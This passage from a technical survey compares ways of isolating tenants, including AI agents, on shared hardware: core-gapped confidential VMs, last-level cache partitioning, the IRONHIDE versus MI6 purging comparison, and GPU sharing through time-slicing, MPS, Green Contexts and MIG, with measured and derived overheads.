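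Server programs lost more. Nginx lost 23.9% of its throughput with 10 hardware threads and 22.8% with 28. With 10 threads, giving one to the hypervisor reduced throughput by 10.0%, and other overheads, such as rerouted exits, reduced what was left by 15.4%. With 28 threads, the two losses were 3.6% and 19.9%. In a larger virtual machine, the reserved thread is a smaller share of the total, but it also has more guest requests to handle. Beyond 28 threads, it became a bottleneck and throughput fell sharply. Memcached, which keeps frequently used data in memory for other programs, needs the hypervisor more often. Its throughput under Quarantine peaked at 10 threads, where it was 17.4% below the baseline.

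Hertogh and colleagues argue that Quarantine slows programs less than the usual collection of patches for individual leaks, which made LMbench operations take 95% longer. But they measured the patches on an older Intel processor, and Quarantine on a newer AMD one with the patches turned off where possible. The difference in slowdown is large enough to make their ranking plausible for programs that spend most of their time on system calls, but testing both on the same machine would give much stronger evidence.

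### Core-gapped confidential VMs

Quarantine trusts the hypervisor to keep guests on separate cores. The owner of a confidential VM has no reason to trust it. Castes and Baumann (2024), in *Sharing is leaking*, therefore give this job to the security monitor, a small piece of firmware that both the owner and the host trust. They call the method core gapping, and it works as follows:

1. The host's operating-system kernel moves its own tasks off a core and hands the core to the monitor.
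2. The monitor ties one of the guest's virtual processors to that core. It refuses to run that virtual processor anywhere else, or any other virtual machine there, until the guest shuts down.
3. When the guest needs the hypervisor, the monitor writes the reason and a few register values to shared memory, then sends a signal to a host core.
4. The host core does the work and writes a request to resume the guest.
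5. The monitor, which has been watching the shared memory, restarts the guest.

On an Arm server, an empty request by this route took 2.76 microseconds. Shorter requests, such as changes to page tables, took 0.26 microseconds because the host core simply waited for the answer. A call to firmware on the same core took more than 12.8 microseconds, mainly because of protections against leaks, and this call is only one part of a confidential VM's exit.

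Dedicated cores can therefore speed up a program with many exits. At 10,000 exits per second, an exit time of 12.8 microseconds on a shared core would add 12.8% to run time, while 2.76 microseconds with dedicated cores would add 2.8%. The guest's data also stays in the core's caches, because the hypervisor no longer runs there and so doesn't push it out. Exits are slower with dedicated cores than in an ordinary virtual machine without such protections, however, because that machine can switch quickly on the same core.

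These times exclude the hypervisor's own work. In a processor benchmark, the full delay between an exit and the guest's restart was about 26 microseconds, so reducing the number of exits is worthwhile. *Reflections on core gapping*, a blog post about the project, gives an example with 64 virtual processors, each with 100 timer interrupts per second. Each interrupt causes two exits, so a single host core must handle 12,800 exits per second. At 3 microseconds each, they take only 3.8% of the core's time, but they delay more urgent work.

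Castes and Baumann let the monitor handle timers and signals between virtual processors itself. This reduced total exits in the benchmark from 37,712 to 1,324. A signal between virtual processors took 2.22 microseconds, compared with 43.9 before the change and 3.85 in an ordinary virtual machine. One host core could then serve 63 guest cores without becoming a bottleneck in this benchmark.

The table compares core-gapped virtual machines with ordinary ones on the same number of physical cores. In most of these tests, the core-gapped machine had 15 virtual processors and the ordinary one had 16.

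| Workload | Result with core gapping |
|---|---|
| Redis database, range queries | 25% more throughput, 18% lower average latency |
| Redis, single reads | 13% more throughput, slowest 1% of requests 3% slower |
| Redis, single writes | 9% more throughput, slowest 1% of requests 20% slower |
| Network card with direct guest access | Up to 5% more throughput for large messages, 10–20 µs more latency |
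| Network card emulated by the host | 30–70% less throughput, up to twice the latency |
| Compiling Linux, emulated disk | Similar time |

Giving each program its own cores, cache and memory tends to speed up programs that compute heavily or use hardware directly, but it slows down those that constantly use emulated devices, because every transfer involves the host core. The emulated disk matched the baseline only for transfers above 10 MiB, so an agent's tool that reads and writes many small files without caching could slow down considerably.

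Castes and Baumann did not have a processor with Arm's confidential-computing hardware, so their test system ran the same code without enforcing the isolation or encrypting memory. Their baseline was an ordinary virtual machine, which has faster exits than a confidential one. They expect core gapping to compare better against confidential virtual machines that share cores, but they could not test this.

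Zhou and colleagues remove the hypervisor from the guest's cores. In their design, simple hardware registers confine each core to its own memory and devices, and the guest runs as if on a separate machine. A graph-analysis program ran 10% slower in virtual machines than in this design, and a database had 12% less throughput. Most of the difference comes from simpler address translation. The Intel prototype used for these tests lacked the hardware that would enforce isolation.

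### More domains than cores

Under core gapping, a 256-core processor that reserves one core for the host can run 255 single-core agents at once. The next agent must wait for another to finish, use another server, or take turns on a shared core, with a purge at each switch. Castes and Baumann suggest that the monitor could move virtual processors between cores every few tens of seconds. This would improve their placement but be far too slow to follow an agent's individual tool calls.

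Reserved cores suit agents that compute steadily. In the coding tasks that Choi and colleagues measured, local tools ran 39% of the time, so a core reserved for one such agent would be idle the other 61%. An operator could reserve cores for the most sensitive or busiest agents and let the rest share a pool. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar for burstable machines, which would stay under an ordinary hypervisor inside one slice of the server.

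### The last-level cache

An operator can divide the L3 cache, the last one before main memory, in two ways.

Way partitioning divides a cache by its ways. In a 16-way cache, each piece of data can go in 16 places, one in each way. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) lets the operating system choose which ways a program may fill. If every domain needs at least one way of its own, a 16-way cache can have at most 16 domains.

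Page colouring needs no special hardware. The physical address of a page of memory determines which part of the cache can hold it, and pages that map to the same part have the same colour. The operating system gives different domains pages of different colours. In a 2 MiB cache with 16 ways, each way holds 128 KiB, or 32 pages of 4 KiB, so there are 32 colours. Ge and colleagues used this method to divide the caches in seL4.

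Colouring also ties a domain's share of main memory to its share of the cache, so a domain with a quarter of the colours can use only a quarter of memory, even if it needs little cache and a lot of memory. Colouring rules out large pages too, because a single 2 MiB page would contain all 32 colours. Large pages reduce the work of address translation, so a program with a lot of data may lose more from giving them up than from having a smaller cache.

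The effect of a smaller cache share depends on the program's miss-rate curve, which plots the fraction of cache accesses that miss against cache size. A program's working set is the data it uses repeatedly over a short period. If the working set fits in the program's share, extra cache makes almost no difference. When the share is smaller than the working set, more accesses miss, and the processor has to fetch the data from main memory each time.

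An illustrative program has a working set of 24 MB and looks in the L3 cache 5 million times per second of unprotected run time. Each miss takes an extra 80 nanoseconds. Suppose several domains get equal shares of the 128 MB cache that serves 32 cores on AMD's 256-core processor. If the program accesses its data at random, the fraction of accesses that miss is 1 − (share / 24 MB). With a 16 MB share, a third of accesses miss, so s = 5,000,000 × 1/3 × 0.00000008 = 0.13.

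| Domains | Share of cache each | Extra time, random access | Extra time, repeated loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 MB | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 16 MB | 13% | 40% |
| 16 | 8 MB | 27% | 40% |
| 32 | 4 MB | 33% | 40% |

The last column shows a program that repeatedly goes through all its data in the same order. If the cache always discards the data that has gone unused longest, it discards each item just before the program needs it again, so every access misses once the program's share of the cache is smaller than its working set. Real processors soften this sudden rise by fetching data early and handling several misses at once. An operator can measure the real curve by removing one cache way at a time and timing the program.

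Zhou and colleagues tested a divided cache on a small RISC-V board with a 2 MiB last-level cache. They ran each test program beside a neighbour that constantly read a 2 MiB array. With a shared cache, a program that worked on a 512 KiB array took almost 50% longer. With a divided cache, the neighbour slowed every program by less than 5%. An equal split would give each side 1 MiB, twice the size of the array, which is consistent with the flat part of the curve. The array would no longer fit if the program had only three of the cache's 16 ways, or 384 KiB.

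As in the seL4 tests, whether partitioning helps or hurts therefore depends on how much the neighbours in the baseline disturb the cache.

Hertogh and colleagues found no significant change in performance when they turned off Quarantine's cache partitioning. Their tests used only one guest, though, and the web server repeatedly sent a 64-byte file. Several guests with large working sets would test the partitioning much harder.

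### Main memory and the on-chip network

Dividing the capacity of main memory adds little overhead if each virtual machine already has a fixed amount. Core slicing also requires each slice's memory to be one continuous block. Zhou and colleagues tested this requirement by replaying two months of virtual machine starts and stops from a Microsoft cloud cluster, with more than 750,000 events. Fewer than 0.3% of the virtual machines did not fit in any available block. When each machine could use up to three blocks, all of them fitted.

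Memory bandwidth is harder to divide. Each memory channel has many banks, and each bank can keep only one row of data ready for fast access at a time. One program can therefore slow another by making a bank switch rows. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining slowdown of up to 5% in their cache test to competition for the memory controller. Hertogh and colleagues suggest that the operating system could give each domain separate banks, but they did not build or measure this.

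Separate memory channels would remove more of the competition but greatly slow any program limited by bandwidth, such as text generation. The model in Larabel's test takes up about 8 GB, and the processor has to read nearly all of it for every token. At 50 tokens per second, that is about 400 GB/s, or 70% of the theoretical maximum of the server's 12 channels, which explains why a second thread per core made no difference. With only three channels, a domain would generate about 13 tokens per second at the same efficiency, while the other nine channels might sit idle. The same restriction would barely slow a test suite that rarely needs data from outside its caches.

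The last shared part is the on-chip network, which connects the cores to the L3 cache and the memory controllers. Castes and Baumann list it among the remaining possible side channels, and neither core gapping nor Quarantine divides it. Hardware could give each domain fixed time slots on the network. With 16 domains and equal slots, each would have at most a sixteenth of the capacity, even when the others had nothing to send. MI6's shared cache serves requests in a similar rotation, which is one of the changes that together cause most of MI6's slowdown. Strict slots on a whole network could therefore significantly slow programs that use memory heavily.

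## Clearing and splitting compared on the same programs

The tests described so far measured purging and splitting on different chips, with different programs and baselines, so they don't show which method slows a given job less. *IRONHIDE* (Omar and Khan, 2019) compared the two on one processor with the same set of programs. Its design splits the cores between a protected program and the ordinary programs it works with. On average, this added roughly 7–11% to run time, while a design that purged at every crossing added about 125%. Much of that difference comes from two programs with very frequent crossings, and the published figures for those two are inconsistent with each other.

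### One chip, three protected designs

The experiment used 64 of the 72 cores on a Tilera Tile-Gx72 chip. Each core has small private caches and a 256 KB slice of a shared second-level cache, the last cache before main memory. A mesh network links the cores, and four controllers connect them to memory. The cores are simple by server standards and execute instructions in program order.

Every test program consisted of a protected process and an ordinary one that exchanged data. Omar and Khan set up three protected versions of the system:

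- The SGX-like design imitates Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine. The two processes take turns on all 64 cores and share every cache and memory controller. Each entry to the enclave or exit from it takes an extra 5 microseconds, a fixed delay that Omar and Khan added. This design leaves timing channels open.
- The emulated MI6 copies the main features of the processor by Bourgeat and colleagues. The processes still take turns on all 64 cores, but each owns 32 slices of the second-level cache and half of the memory. At every entry and exit, all the cores purge their private caches and translation buffers in parallel, and the memory controllers empty their queues.
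- IRONHIDE gives each process its own cores, cache slices and memory controllers. Both processes run at the same time and exchange data through a buffer in the ordinary process's memory. Neither leaves its cores, so a crossing needs no purge.

IRONHIDE starts with 32 cores on each side. Its trusted software then looks for a better split, using prerecorded curves of each process's cache misses at different core counts. To change the split, it stops the whole chip, purges the cores that change sides, and moves data out of their cache slices. This takes about 15 milliseconds and happens once per run. Adjusting the split more often might use the hardware better, but each adjustment could reveal something about the protected process.

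### Nine programs and two crossing rates

Seven of the nine programs ran at user level, meaning the protected process mainly exchanged data with another program and seldom needed the operating system. In three of them, a vision pipeline turned raw images into inputs for a protected process, which was either an early image-recognition network (AlexNet or SqueezeNet) or a mission-planning algorithm. Three others analysed a map of California's roads while an ordinary process kept updating it, and the seventh encrypted database queries. The seven programs averaged about 400 crossings a second.

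The remaining two were the data store memcached and the web server lighttpd. Both constantly call the operating-system kernel to read files or send data. The kernel was outside the protected process, so they made about 220,000 crossings a second.

The emulated MI6 took about 32% longer than IRONHIDE on the user-level programs and about 3.1 times as long on the two that relied on the operating system. Across all the programs, Omar and Khan report that IRONHIDE was 2.1 times as fast as the emulated MI6 and 20% faster than the SGX-like design.

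Mean run time relative to a system with no protection was about 1.33 for the SGX-like design and 2.25 for the emulated MI6. Dividing these by IRONHIDE's speedup over each design gives two estimates of its own relative run time, 1.33 / 1.2 = 1.11 and 2.25 / 2.1 = 1.07. Rounding explains most of the difference. The emulated MI6 took 71% longer than the SGX-like design, which implies a speedup over MI6 of 1.71 × 1.2 = 2.05, rounded to 2.1. Dividing 2.25 by 2.05 gives 1.10, so IRONHIDE's relative run time is more likely to be near 1.11 than 1.07.

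The overall averages seem to give memcached and lighttpd as much weight as the other seven programs combined. The published ratio of MI6's run time to IRONHIDE's is 2.1. If all nine programs counted equally, the geometric mean of the ratio would be the ninth root of 1.32⁷ × 3.1², or 1.6. Weighting the two groups equally gives √(1.32 × 3.1), or 2.0, which is much closer to the published figure.

On that assumption, we can also work out the run times of each group. In the SGX-like design, 400 crossings of 5 microseconds each add 0.2%, and nothing is split, so its user-level programs should run at almost exactly the unprotected speed. IRONHIDE took 8.7% longer than the SGX-like design on the same programs. The rest of the table follows from the published ratios.

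| Design | User-level programs (derived) | Memcached and lighttpd (derived) | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX-like | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| Emulated MI6 | 1.43 | 3.5 | 2.25 |
| IRONHIDE | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.07–1.11 (derived) |

As a check, the geometric mean of 1.43 and 3.5 is 2.24, close to the published 2.25. If each program had equal weight, the emulated MI6 would average about 1.75, while IRONHIDE would stay near 1.10. The estimate for spatial isolation therefore depends much less on the choice of programs than the estimate for purging does.

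### Purging at 400 crossings a second

A purge in the emulated MI6 took about 0.19 milliseconds. At 400 crossings a second, purges take 400 × 0.00019 = 0.076 seconds of each second, or 7.6%. Omar and Khan counted the crossings while the emulated MI6 was running, so this is a share of MI6's run time, which is 1.32 times IRONHIDE's. As a share of IRONHIDE's run time, it is 0.076 × 1.32, or about 10%. Waiting for purges therefore accounts for about 10 of the 32 percentage points between the two designs.

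Some of the other 22 points come from the slow start after each purge. Misses in the private caches were up to 5.9 times as frequent under MI6 as under IRONHIDE. The rest comes from how the two designs divide the chip. The emulated MI6 gives each process half of the second-level cache regardless of need. It also gives each process all 64 cores during its turn, which many programs can't use well. One of the map programs, which counts triangles of connected roads, spent so much time coordinating its threads that IRONHIDE gave it two cores and left 62 for the process that updated the map.

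Two earlier drafts of the paper help separate these effects. One compared splitting with a schedule that ran one program to the end before starting the other, so it purged only twice. Splitting was still 11.5% faster on average. When SqueezeNet was paired with triangle counting, however, the two methods were about equally fast, because moving many cores and their data between the programs took time. The other draft paired programs that did not communicate, and splitting was 8% faster. These results suggest that roughly a third of the 32% is unrelated to purging.

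A poor split can cancel this advantage. For the pairs that did not communicate, a split 10% away from the best one made IRONHIDE slower than the emulated MI6. With a perfect split for every program, IRONHIDE would have been 2.3 times as fast as the emulated MI6 in the final tests, and its run time would have been 2.25 / 2.3 = 0.98 times the run time with no protection. Isolation does not speed programs up by itself, so the 7–11% is a net figure, after better use of the cores has offset some of the overhead of splitting the cache and memory.

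### The figures for memcached and lighttpd

The same calculation gives an impossible result for the other group. At 220,000 crossings a second and 0.19 milliseconds each, purging would take 41.8 seconds out of every second. A chip that did nothing but purge could manage only about 5,300 a second. Yet the emulated MI6 took only 3.1 times as long as IRONHIDE, so the crossing rate, the purge time and the slowdown can't all be right for the same set-up.

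The rate may come from a run without purges, where crossings could happen much more often. That would make the rate possible, but the emulated MI6 would then take more than 40 times as long as the unprotected system, whereas the derived figure is 3.5.

Omar and Khan may also have added up crossings on all 64 cores. Each core would then make about 3,440 crossings a second, and purging would add 0.65 seconds to each second of work, which is plausible for MI6. But for the SGX-like design, 3,440 crossings of 5 microseconds each would add only 1.7%, far less than the 77% overhead derived for these programs.

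A third possibility is that purges were much shorter in these programs, perhaps because the caches held little changed data after a brief system call. The derived gap between MI6 and IRONHIDE is 3.5 − 1.13 = 2.37 seconds per second of unprotected work, so 220,000 purges could take at most 11 microseconds each. The single-instruction purge by Li and colleagues needed about 16,000 cycles for a data cache of the same size, or 16 microseconds at 1 GHz. The emulated MI6 purged in software, by reading a block of memory as large as the cache, so 11 microseconds seems too short.

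The emulation could instead have handled several requests per purge. About 12,500 purges a second, one for every 18 crossings, would fit the slowdown, but the paper describes a purge at every entry and exit. None of these explanations fits all the evidence, so the 3.1 figure is weak evidence for how the slowdown from purging grows at high crossing rates. It is consistent with the simpler point that a purge of this length is too slow for a program that makes hundreds of thousands of system calls a second.

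### How far the comparison carries over

The 0.19-millisecond purge puts temporal isolation at a disadvantage. The purge is slow because the chip has no single instruction that does all of it, and because 64 cores and the memory controllers must all finish purging before the next process can start. The fence.t instruction of Wistoff and colleagues would take about 22 microseconds at 1 GHz. With a purge that fast, 400 crossings would take up 0.9% of each second instead of 7.6%. MI6's user-level programs would take about 23% longer than IRONHIDE's instead of 32%, so most of the difference would remain.

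However, tests on the simple cores probably understate the slow start after a purge. The branch predictor caused most of it in the original MI6, and a core that executes instructions in order usually depends less on its predictor. The two errors have opposite effects, and only a test on a current server processor would show which is larger.

The 5-microsecond crossing time in the SGX-like design is an assumption based on *Regaining Lost Cycles with HotCalls* (Weisse, Bertacco and Austin, 2017). That paper reports about 8,600 cycles for an empty call into an enclave and 14,200 with cold caches, or 2.2 to 3.5 microseconds on a 4 GHz processor. Using 2.2 microseconds would reduce the SGX-like design's derived run time for memcached and lighttpd from 1.77 to about 1.33, still above IRONHIDE's 1.13.

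But the SGX-like design is a poor guide to the performance of SGX itself, because a fixed delay leaves out part of a real enclave's slowdown. Weisse and colleagues found that when data was not in the cache, an access to encrypted memory took 400 cycles, compared with 308 for ordinary memory. In their tests of memcached, lighttpd and a program for encrypted network connections, throughput fell by as much as 79%, equivalent to a run time 4.8 times as long.

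Weisse and colleagues also showed that existing processors can achieve much of the gain from avoiding crossings. Their method passes each request through shared memory instead of switching in and out of the enclave, much as IRONHIDE does. It took 620 cycles per request in most cases and raised the throughput of the three programs by 2.6–3.7 times. It does not separate caches or memory, so it provides the fast crossings of spatial isolation but not the protection against timing leaks.

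The single reconfiguration matters most for short jobs. It takes 15 milliseconds, as long as about 79 purges in the emulated MI6. A user-level program reaches that many purges after 0.2 seconds. An agent's tool that runs for 50 milliseconds would spend nearly a quarter of its total time waiting for the cores to be divided. In an early draft, such a change took about 113 milliseconds, mostly to move data between cache slices, which would raise the break-even point from 0.2 to 1.5 seconds. A fixed split avoids the wait but risks giving one side too many cores.

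IRONHIDE also separates only two groups at a time. If the two agents in the running example both needed protection, they would take turns on the protected cores, with a purge at every switch. Each agent could still exchange data with its own ordinary processes without purging.

The neural networks are the most dated part of the experiment. AlexNet and SqueezeNet recognize one image at a time and are far smaller than a language model. Because IRONHIDE splits the memory controllers, a language model limited by memory bandwidth could lose about half its speed, so the 9% overhead for user-level programs in 2019 is weak evidence of how much such a model would slow down.

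Later designs took up the same idea. In *OPTIMUS*, Omar, D'Agostino and Khan (2020) proposed another scheme for dividing hardware dynamically. In *Protecting Enclaves from Intra-Core Side-Channel Attacks through Physical Isolation*, van der Maas and Moore (2020) physically separated enclaves from other programs and reorganized the memory hierarchy around which enclave owns which data. Castes and Baumann tested core gapping in a setting closer to current cloud servers, but did not compare splitting with purging.

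## Sharing one GPU by turns or by partitions

Programs that share a GPU can take turns on the whole chip or run side by side on separate parts of it. NVIDIA's GPUs offer four main methods: time-slicing, Multi-Process Service (MPS), Green Contexts and Multi-Instance GPU (MIG). Only MIG divides both the compute units and the memory. Apart from the effect of having a smaller share of the GPU, MIG slows most programs very little, but its partitions come in a few fixed sizes, so a lot of the GPU can go unused.

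Operators have a strong reason to share GPUs, which can sit mostly idle. *Tally* (Zhao, Jayarajan and Pekhimenko, 2025) cites a study of an Alibaba cluster in which the median GPU utilization was 4.2%. Our two agents would also leave a GPU mostly idle, since each needs its ranking model briefly after a search and then waits for the large remote model.

### How a GPU runs work

The A100, an older data-centre GPU, has 108 compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. The H100, from the later Hopper generation, has 132. Each unit has its own small, fast memory, and all the units share an L2 cache, the GPU's main memory and the controllers between the two. Separate copy engines move data to and from the CPU's memory.

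When an agent asks its ranking model to score a document, the work goes through these steps:

1. The agent's program copies the text to GPU memory and puts a series of GPU kernels in a queue.
2. The GPU divides each GPU kernel into thread blocks, which are independent pieces of the same calculation.
3. The GPU assigns each block to one compute unit. When a block finishes, another can take its place.
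4. The program copies the score back.

A small model that handles one request at a time often has too few blocks to fill the chip, so another program could use the idle units. Each process normally has its own context, which holds its GPU memory and queued work. The four sharing methods differ mainly in how they handle contexts and blocks.

### Four ways to share

Time-slicing is the default way to share a GPU. *Berth* (Khodabandehlou, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured turns of about 2 milliseconds on an A100. When a turn ends, the GPU stops the running GPU kernel, even partway through, and switches to the next context that has work. If a context runs out of work early, the GPU switches immediately. A process has all the compute units during its turn, but nothing limits how much memory it takes. CERN's *Efficient Access to Shared GPU Resources* (2023) reported that eight large simulations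 on one GPU ran out of memory.

MPS lets several processes run at once through a single shared context. Blocks from different processes occupy different compute units, and the operator can cap each process's share. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* that MPS keeps the processes' memory addresses apart, but the processes compete for memory capacity, bandwidth and the L2 cache. A fatal error in one process also stops the others running on the GPU, so Schieffer and colleagues consider MPS unsuitable for separate users.

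Green Contexts reserve a GPU's compute units for particular kernels, in groups of eight on Hopper and later GPUs. The contexts share everything else and usually belong to a single program. *AgentServe* (2026), a system for serving language models to agents, uses them to separate prefill, which reads the prompt, from decode, which generates the answer one token at a time. It creates ten contexts at startup, ranging from 10% to 100% of the compute units, because creating a context takes much longer than switching to an existing one. *Nexus* (2025) uses the same method inside vLLM, a widely used serving program.

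MIG divides the GPU's hardware into partitions, each of which looks to a program like a small separate GPU. On the H100 that Schieffer and colleagues tested, MIG splits the memory into eight slices and the compute units into seven, and the operator combines these slices into at most seven partitions. Each memory slice includes part of the L2 cache, its own path through the memory controllers and a share of the copy engines.

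| Method | Compute units | GPU memory | L2 cache and bandwidth | Faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | All units, in turn | Separate contexts, no limit on use | Shared | Separate contexts, no hardware barrier |
| MPS | Shared, with optional caps | Separate addresses, shared capacity | Shared | A fatal error stops all active processes |
| Green Contexts | Reserved | Shared | Shared | Shared within the program |
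| MIG | Reserved | Fixed share | Fixed share | Separate partitions |

The first three methods also use more memory for their own records. Schieffer and colleagues measured about 600 MB per process under time-slicing and 60 MB per process in a small MIG partition. MPS used about 600 MB in total, however many processes shared it.

### The overhead of taking turns

CERN found that turning on time-slicing added at most about 2.5% to run time when only one process used the GPU. When two copies of a particle simulation shared it, they took about 38% longer than twice the time of a single copy, a 28% loss of throughput. Fine-tuning a machine-learning model took about 11% longer. In a test that did only matrix arithmetic on the GPU's tensor cores, throughput fell by 1.4%. Running four or eight processes added little further overhead.

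The cost model explains part of this range. Khodabandehlou and colleagues found that a switch takes about 0.2 milliseconds. If two busy programs alternate every 2 milliseconds, there are 500 switches per second of work, so n × c = 500 × 0.0002 = 0.10, or 10% extra time. That is close to CERN's 11% for fine-tuning, although the switch time and CERN's figure come from different machines. In another test by Khodabandehlou and colleagues, a tiny task interrupted a busy program once every 20–60 milliseconds, and the busy program lost 1.2% of its throughput.

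The 38% figure needs a further explanation, which may be that each program has to refill its caches after a switch, as on an ordinary processor. But Khodabandehlou and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind in a training job, which kept 54–56% of its normal throughput with 57% of the GPU's time. CERN's simulation may have depended more on cached data.

Time-slicing also makes short requests wait. A kernel that took 0.05 milliseconds on an idle A100 took a median of 0.27 milliseconds, and at worst 2.26 milliseconds, when it shared the GPU with a program that ran very long kernels. The GPU's settings for longer turns reduce the number of switches, but they raised the longest wait to 34 or 43 milliseconds.

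These overheads are for taking turns, which is only one part of temporal isolation. None of these studies reports clearing the GPU's caches between turns, so a switch that also cleared them could take considerably longer.

### Deadlines beside a noisy neighbour

*Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) tests whether another program on the same GPU can make a model miss its deadlines. It covers MPS and MIG on an A100, and MPS and Green Contexts on Jetson Orin boards, which are small computers with built-in GPUs. The six models recognized images, one at a time.

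The researchers first ran each model alone, raising the image rate until an image was late, to find the highest rate at which every image finished on time. They then checked the best candidate rate on three batches of 1,000 images. The result therefore depends on the slowest images, not the average. On the A100, the MIG partition had three of the seven compute slices and half the memory. On the Orin Nano, a Green Context had four of the eight compute units.

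| Model | A100, whole GPU (images/s) | A100, MIG partition | Rate lost | Orin Nano, whole GPU (images/s) | Orin Nano, Green Context | Rate lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 147 | 123 | 16% | 134 | 79 | 41% |
| ResNet18 | 129 | 118 | 9% | 127 | 70 | 45% |
| ConvNeXt Base | 61 | 54 | 11% | 58 | 35 | 40% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95 | 76 | 20% | 58 | 36 | 38% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 52 | 52 | None | 33 | 18 | 45% |
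| ViT-L/32 | 55 | 55 | None | 42 | 24 | 43% |

MPS is missing from the table because its rates were the same as the whole GPU's. A process that runs alone under MPS can use every compute unit.

The rate falls mostly because the workload has a smaller share of the hardware. If the other half of the GPU does the same work at the same rate, the total rate is higher than on the undivided GPU, by 60–100% on the A100 and 9–24% on the Orin Nano. The A100 gains more because processing a single image leaves much of it idle.

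Martín and colleagues measured the overhead of MIG itself by giving one partition the whole A100 and comparing it with the same GPU without MIG. Throughput was only slightly lower with MIG. *An Analysis of Collocation on GPUs for Deep Learning Training* (Robroek, Yousefzadeh-Asl-Miandoab and Tözün, 2022) had also found little difference in training time on an A100 with and without MIG. Green Contexts had no measurable overhead on the Orin Nano.

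The zeros in the table are weak evidence that large models lose nothing in a partition. Martín and colleagues suggest that the two largest models kept their full rate on the A100 because they have enough parallel work to keep the compute units busy. But such a model should slow down when it has fewer units, and in their separate test of partition sizes, the throughput of ConvNeXt Large did rise in proportion to size. Something outside the GPU, such as the main processor's work on each image, may have limited the rate in the deadline test.

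Martín and colleagues then added the noisy neighbour, a second copy of the same model that started at one image per second and gradually sped up. On the A100, medium-sized models missed the most deadlines under time-slicing, far fewer under MPS and almost none under MIG. The largest models also did much better under MPS than under time-slicing, and missed some deadlines under MIG when the neighbour was busiest. The smallest models rarely missed deadlines under any of the three methods.

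However, the deadlines under MIG were easier to meet, because each model ran at the highest rate its partition could sustain alone. ViT-B/16 had to process 76 images a second under MIG but 95 under MPS. For this model, MIG provides steadier timing at a 20% lower rate.

Green Contexts did not keep the models from missing deadlines on the Orin Nano. The board approached its 20-watt power limit, and the GPU's clock speed at times fell to about half its maximum. Martín and colleagues repeated the test on the Orin AGX, a larger board that can draw 50 watts, keeping four compute units per model and the Nano's maximum clock speed. The models missed almost no deadlines, so the shared power supply, which no partition divides, had caused most of the missed deadlines on the Nano. Another workload that used much more memory bandwidth might still cause delays, because Green Contexts don't divide the memory.

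### Language models on Hopper

Schieffer and colleagues found the same power problem on an H100. One copy of a GPT-2 training program drew 500–650 watts. Seven copies in separate MIG partitions together exceeded the GPU's 700-watt limit, so the GPU repeatedly lowered the clock speed for all seven.

Sharing still increased total throughput in most of their tests. Across scientific and machine-learning programs, running seven copies at once gave about 1.4 times the throughput of running them one after another on the whole GPU. Llama 3, the language model in the tests, used 35% of the available memory bandwidth under time-slicing, 52% under MPS and 58% under MIG. The speed of text generation usually depends on memory bandwidth, so these figures suggest that MIG generated text fastest. A fluid-dynamics program and a quantum simulation did better under MPS, because a small MIG partition cannot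 use more than its fixed share of the bandwidth.

MIG cut the speed of explicit copies from the main processor to the GPU from 333 GiB per second to 44, even when one partition had the whole GPU. Schieffer and colleagues suspect a software bug. But GPU kernels that read the main processor's memory directly reached up to 348 GiB per second. A program that often loads new data could therefore slow down far more under MIG than the throughput tests suggest.

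Partitions also share the connection to the main processor. On this H100, a program in the smallest partition could use all of the connection's bandwidth in one direction. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) reports that competition for PCIe, the more common type of connection, makes the slowest language-model requests take much longer.

Khodabandehlou and colleagues tested language models sharing a GPU with background jobs, such as training another model. The targets for each request were a first token within 250 milliseconds and no more than 25 milliseconds for each later token. For small Qwen models on an A100, time-slicing and ordinary MPS met both targets for at most 3.1% of requests to the worst-served model. On a GH200, which contains a Hopper GPU, time-slicing met them for 91.3%, because the faster GPU finishes each step in fewer turns.

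A larger model with 7 billion parameters removed most of that advantage. The table shows results on the GH200 for the worst-served model in each test. Berth, the researchers' own system, holds back the background job's GPU kernels when a request needs the GPU, and usually also shortens the job's turns.

| Method | Requests that met both targets | Background job |
|---|---|---|
| Time-slicing | 1.9–46.3% | Ran alongside |
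| MPS with fixed caps | 7.8–98.2% | Ran alongside |
| MIG | 99.9–100% | No partition left |
| Berth | 98.1–100% | 27–52% of normal throughput |

MIG protected the model fully but left no room for other work because the model took up 49 GB and needed the largest partition. That doesn't matter if the operator wants the model to respond quickly and has no background work.

The ranking of methods also depends on how long the GPU kernels run. *Programmable GPU-Accelerated dApps for Real-Time Edge Inference and ISAC* (2025) tested small radio-processing programs on a GH200. Their median latency under MPS was within about 10% of that under MIG, while time-slicing added about 0.5 milliseconds. MPS is good enough for many short, mutually trusted tasks, but it can perform very badly alongside a job whose blocks occupy the compute units for a long time.

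### Fixed sizes and idle slices

The main performance cost of MIG often comes from its choice of partition sizes. Schieffer and colleagues measured these on a 96 GB H100.

| Nominal size | Most per GPU | Usable memory each | Compute units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB | 7 | 11 GiB | 16 |
| 24 GB, less compute | 4 | 23 GiB | 26 |
| 24 GB, more compute | 3 | 23 GiB | 32 |
| 48 GB | 2 | 46.5 GiB | 60 |
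| 96 GB | 1 | 94.5 GiB | 132 |

If each agent's ranking model needs 10 GiB, including working data, seven agents from different companies can share the GPU. They use 7 × 16 = 112 of its 132 compute units. The other 20 (15%) stay idle because MIG supports at most seven partitions.

If a new version of the model needs 13 GiB, it no longer fits in the smallest partition, so each agent needs a 24 GB partition and leaves 10 GiB of its usable memory idle. The GPU now holds four agents instead of seven, which raises each agent's share of the GPU's price from a seventh to a quarter, an increase of 75%. Together, the four models use 52 GiB, or 55% of the memory of a single full-size partition. Each model might run faster, though, because it has 26 compute units instead of 16.

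Schieffer and colleagues describe a quantum simulation that needs 16 GB of memory but has to take a 24 GB partition, leaving a third of it empty. They tried using a smaller partition and keeping part of the data in the main processor's memory. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the program needs that data. They scored each option by its speed relative to the hardware it left idle. For Llama 3, the small partition with extra outside memory scored best only when they gave no additional weight to speed. For a vector database, which searches documents by similarity, it still scored best when they gave speed a little additional weight. The database needed the extra memory only briefly.

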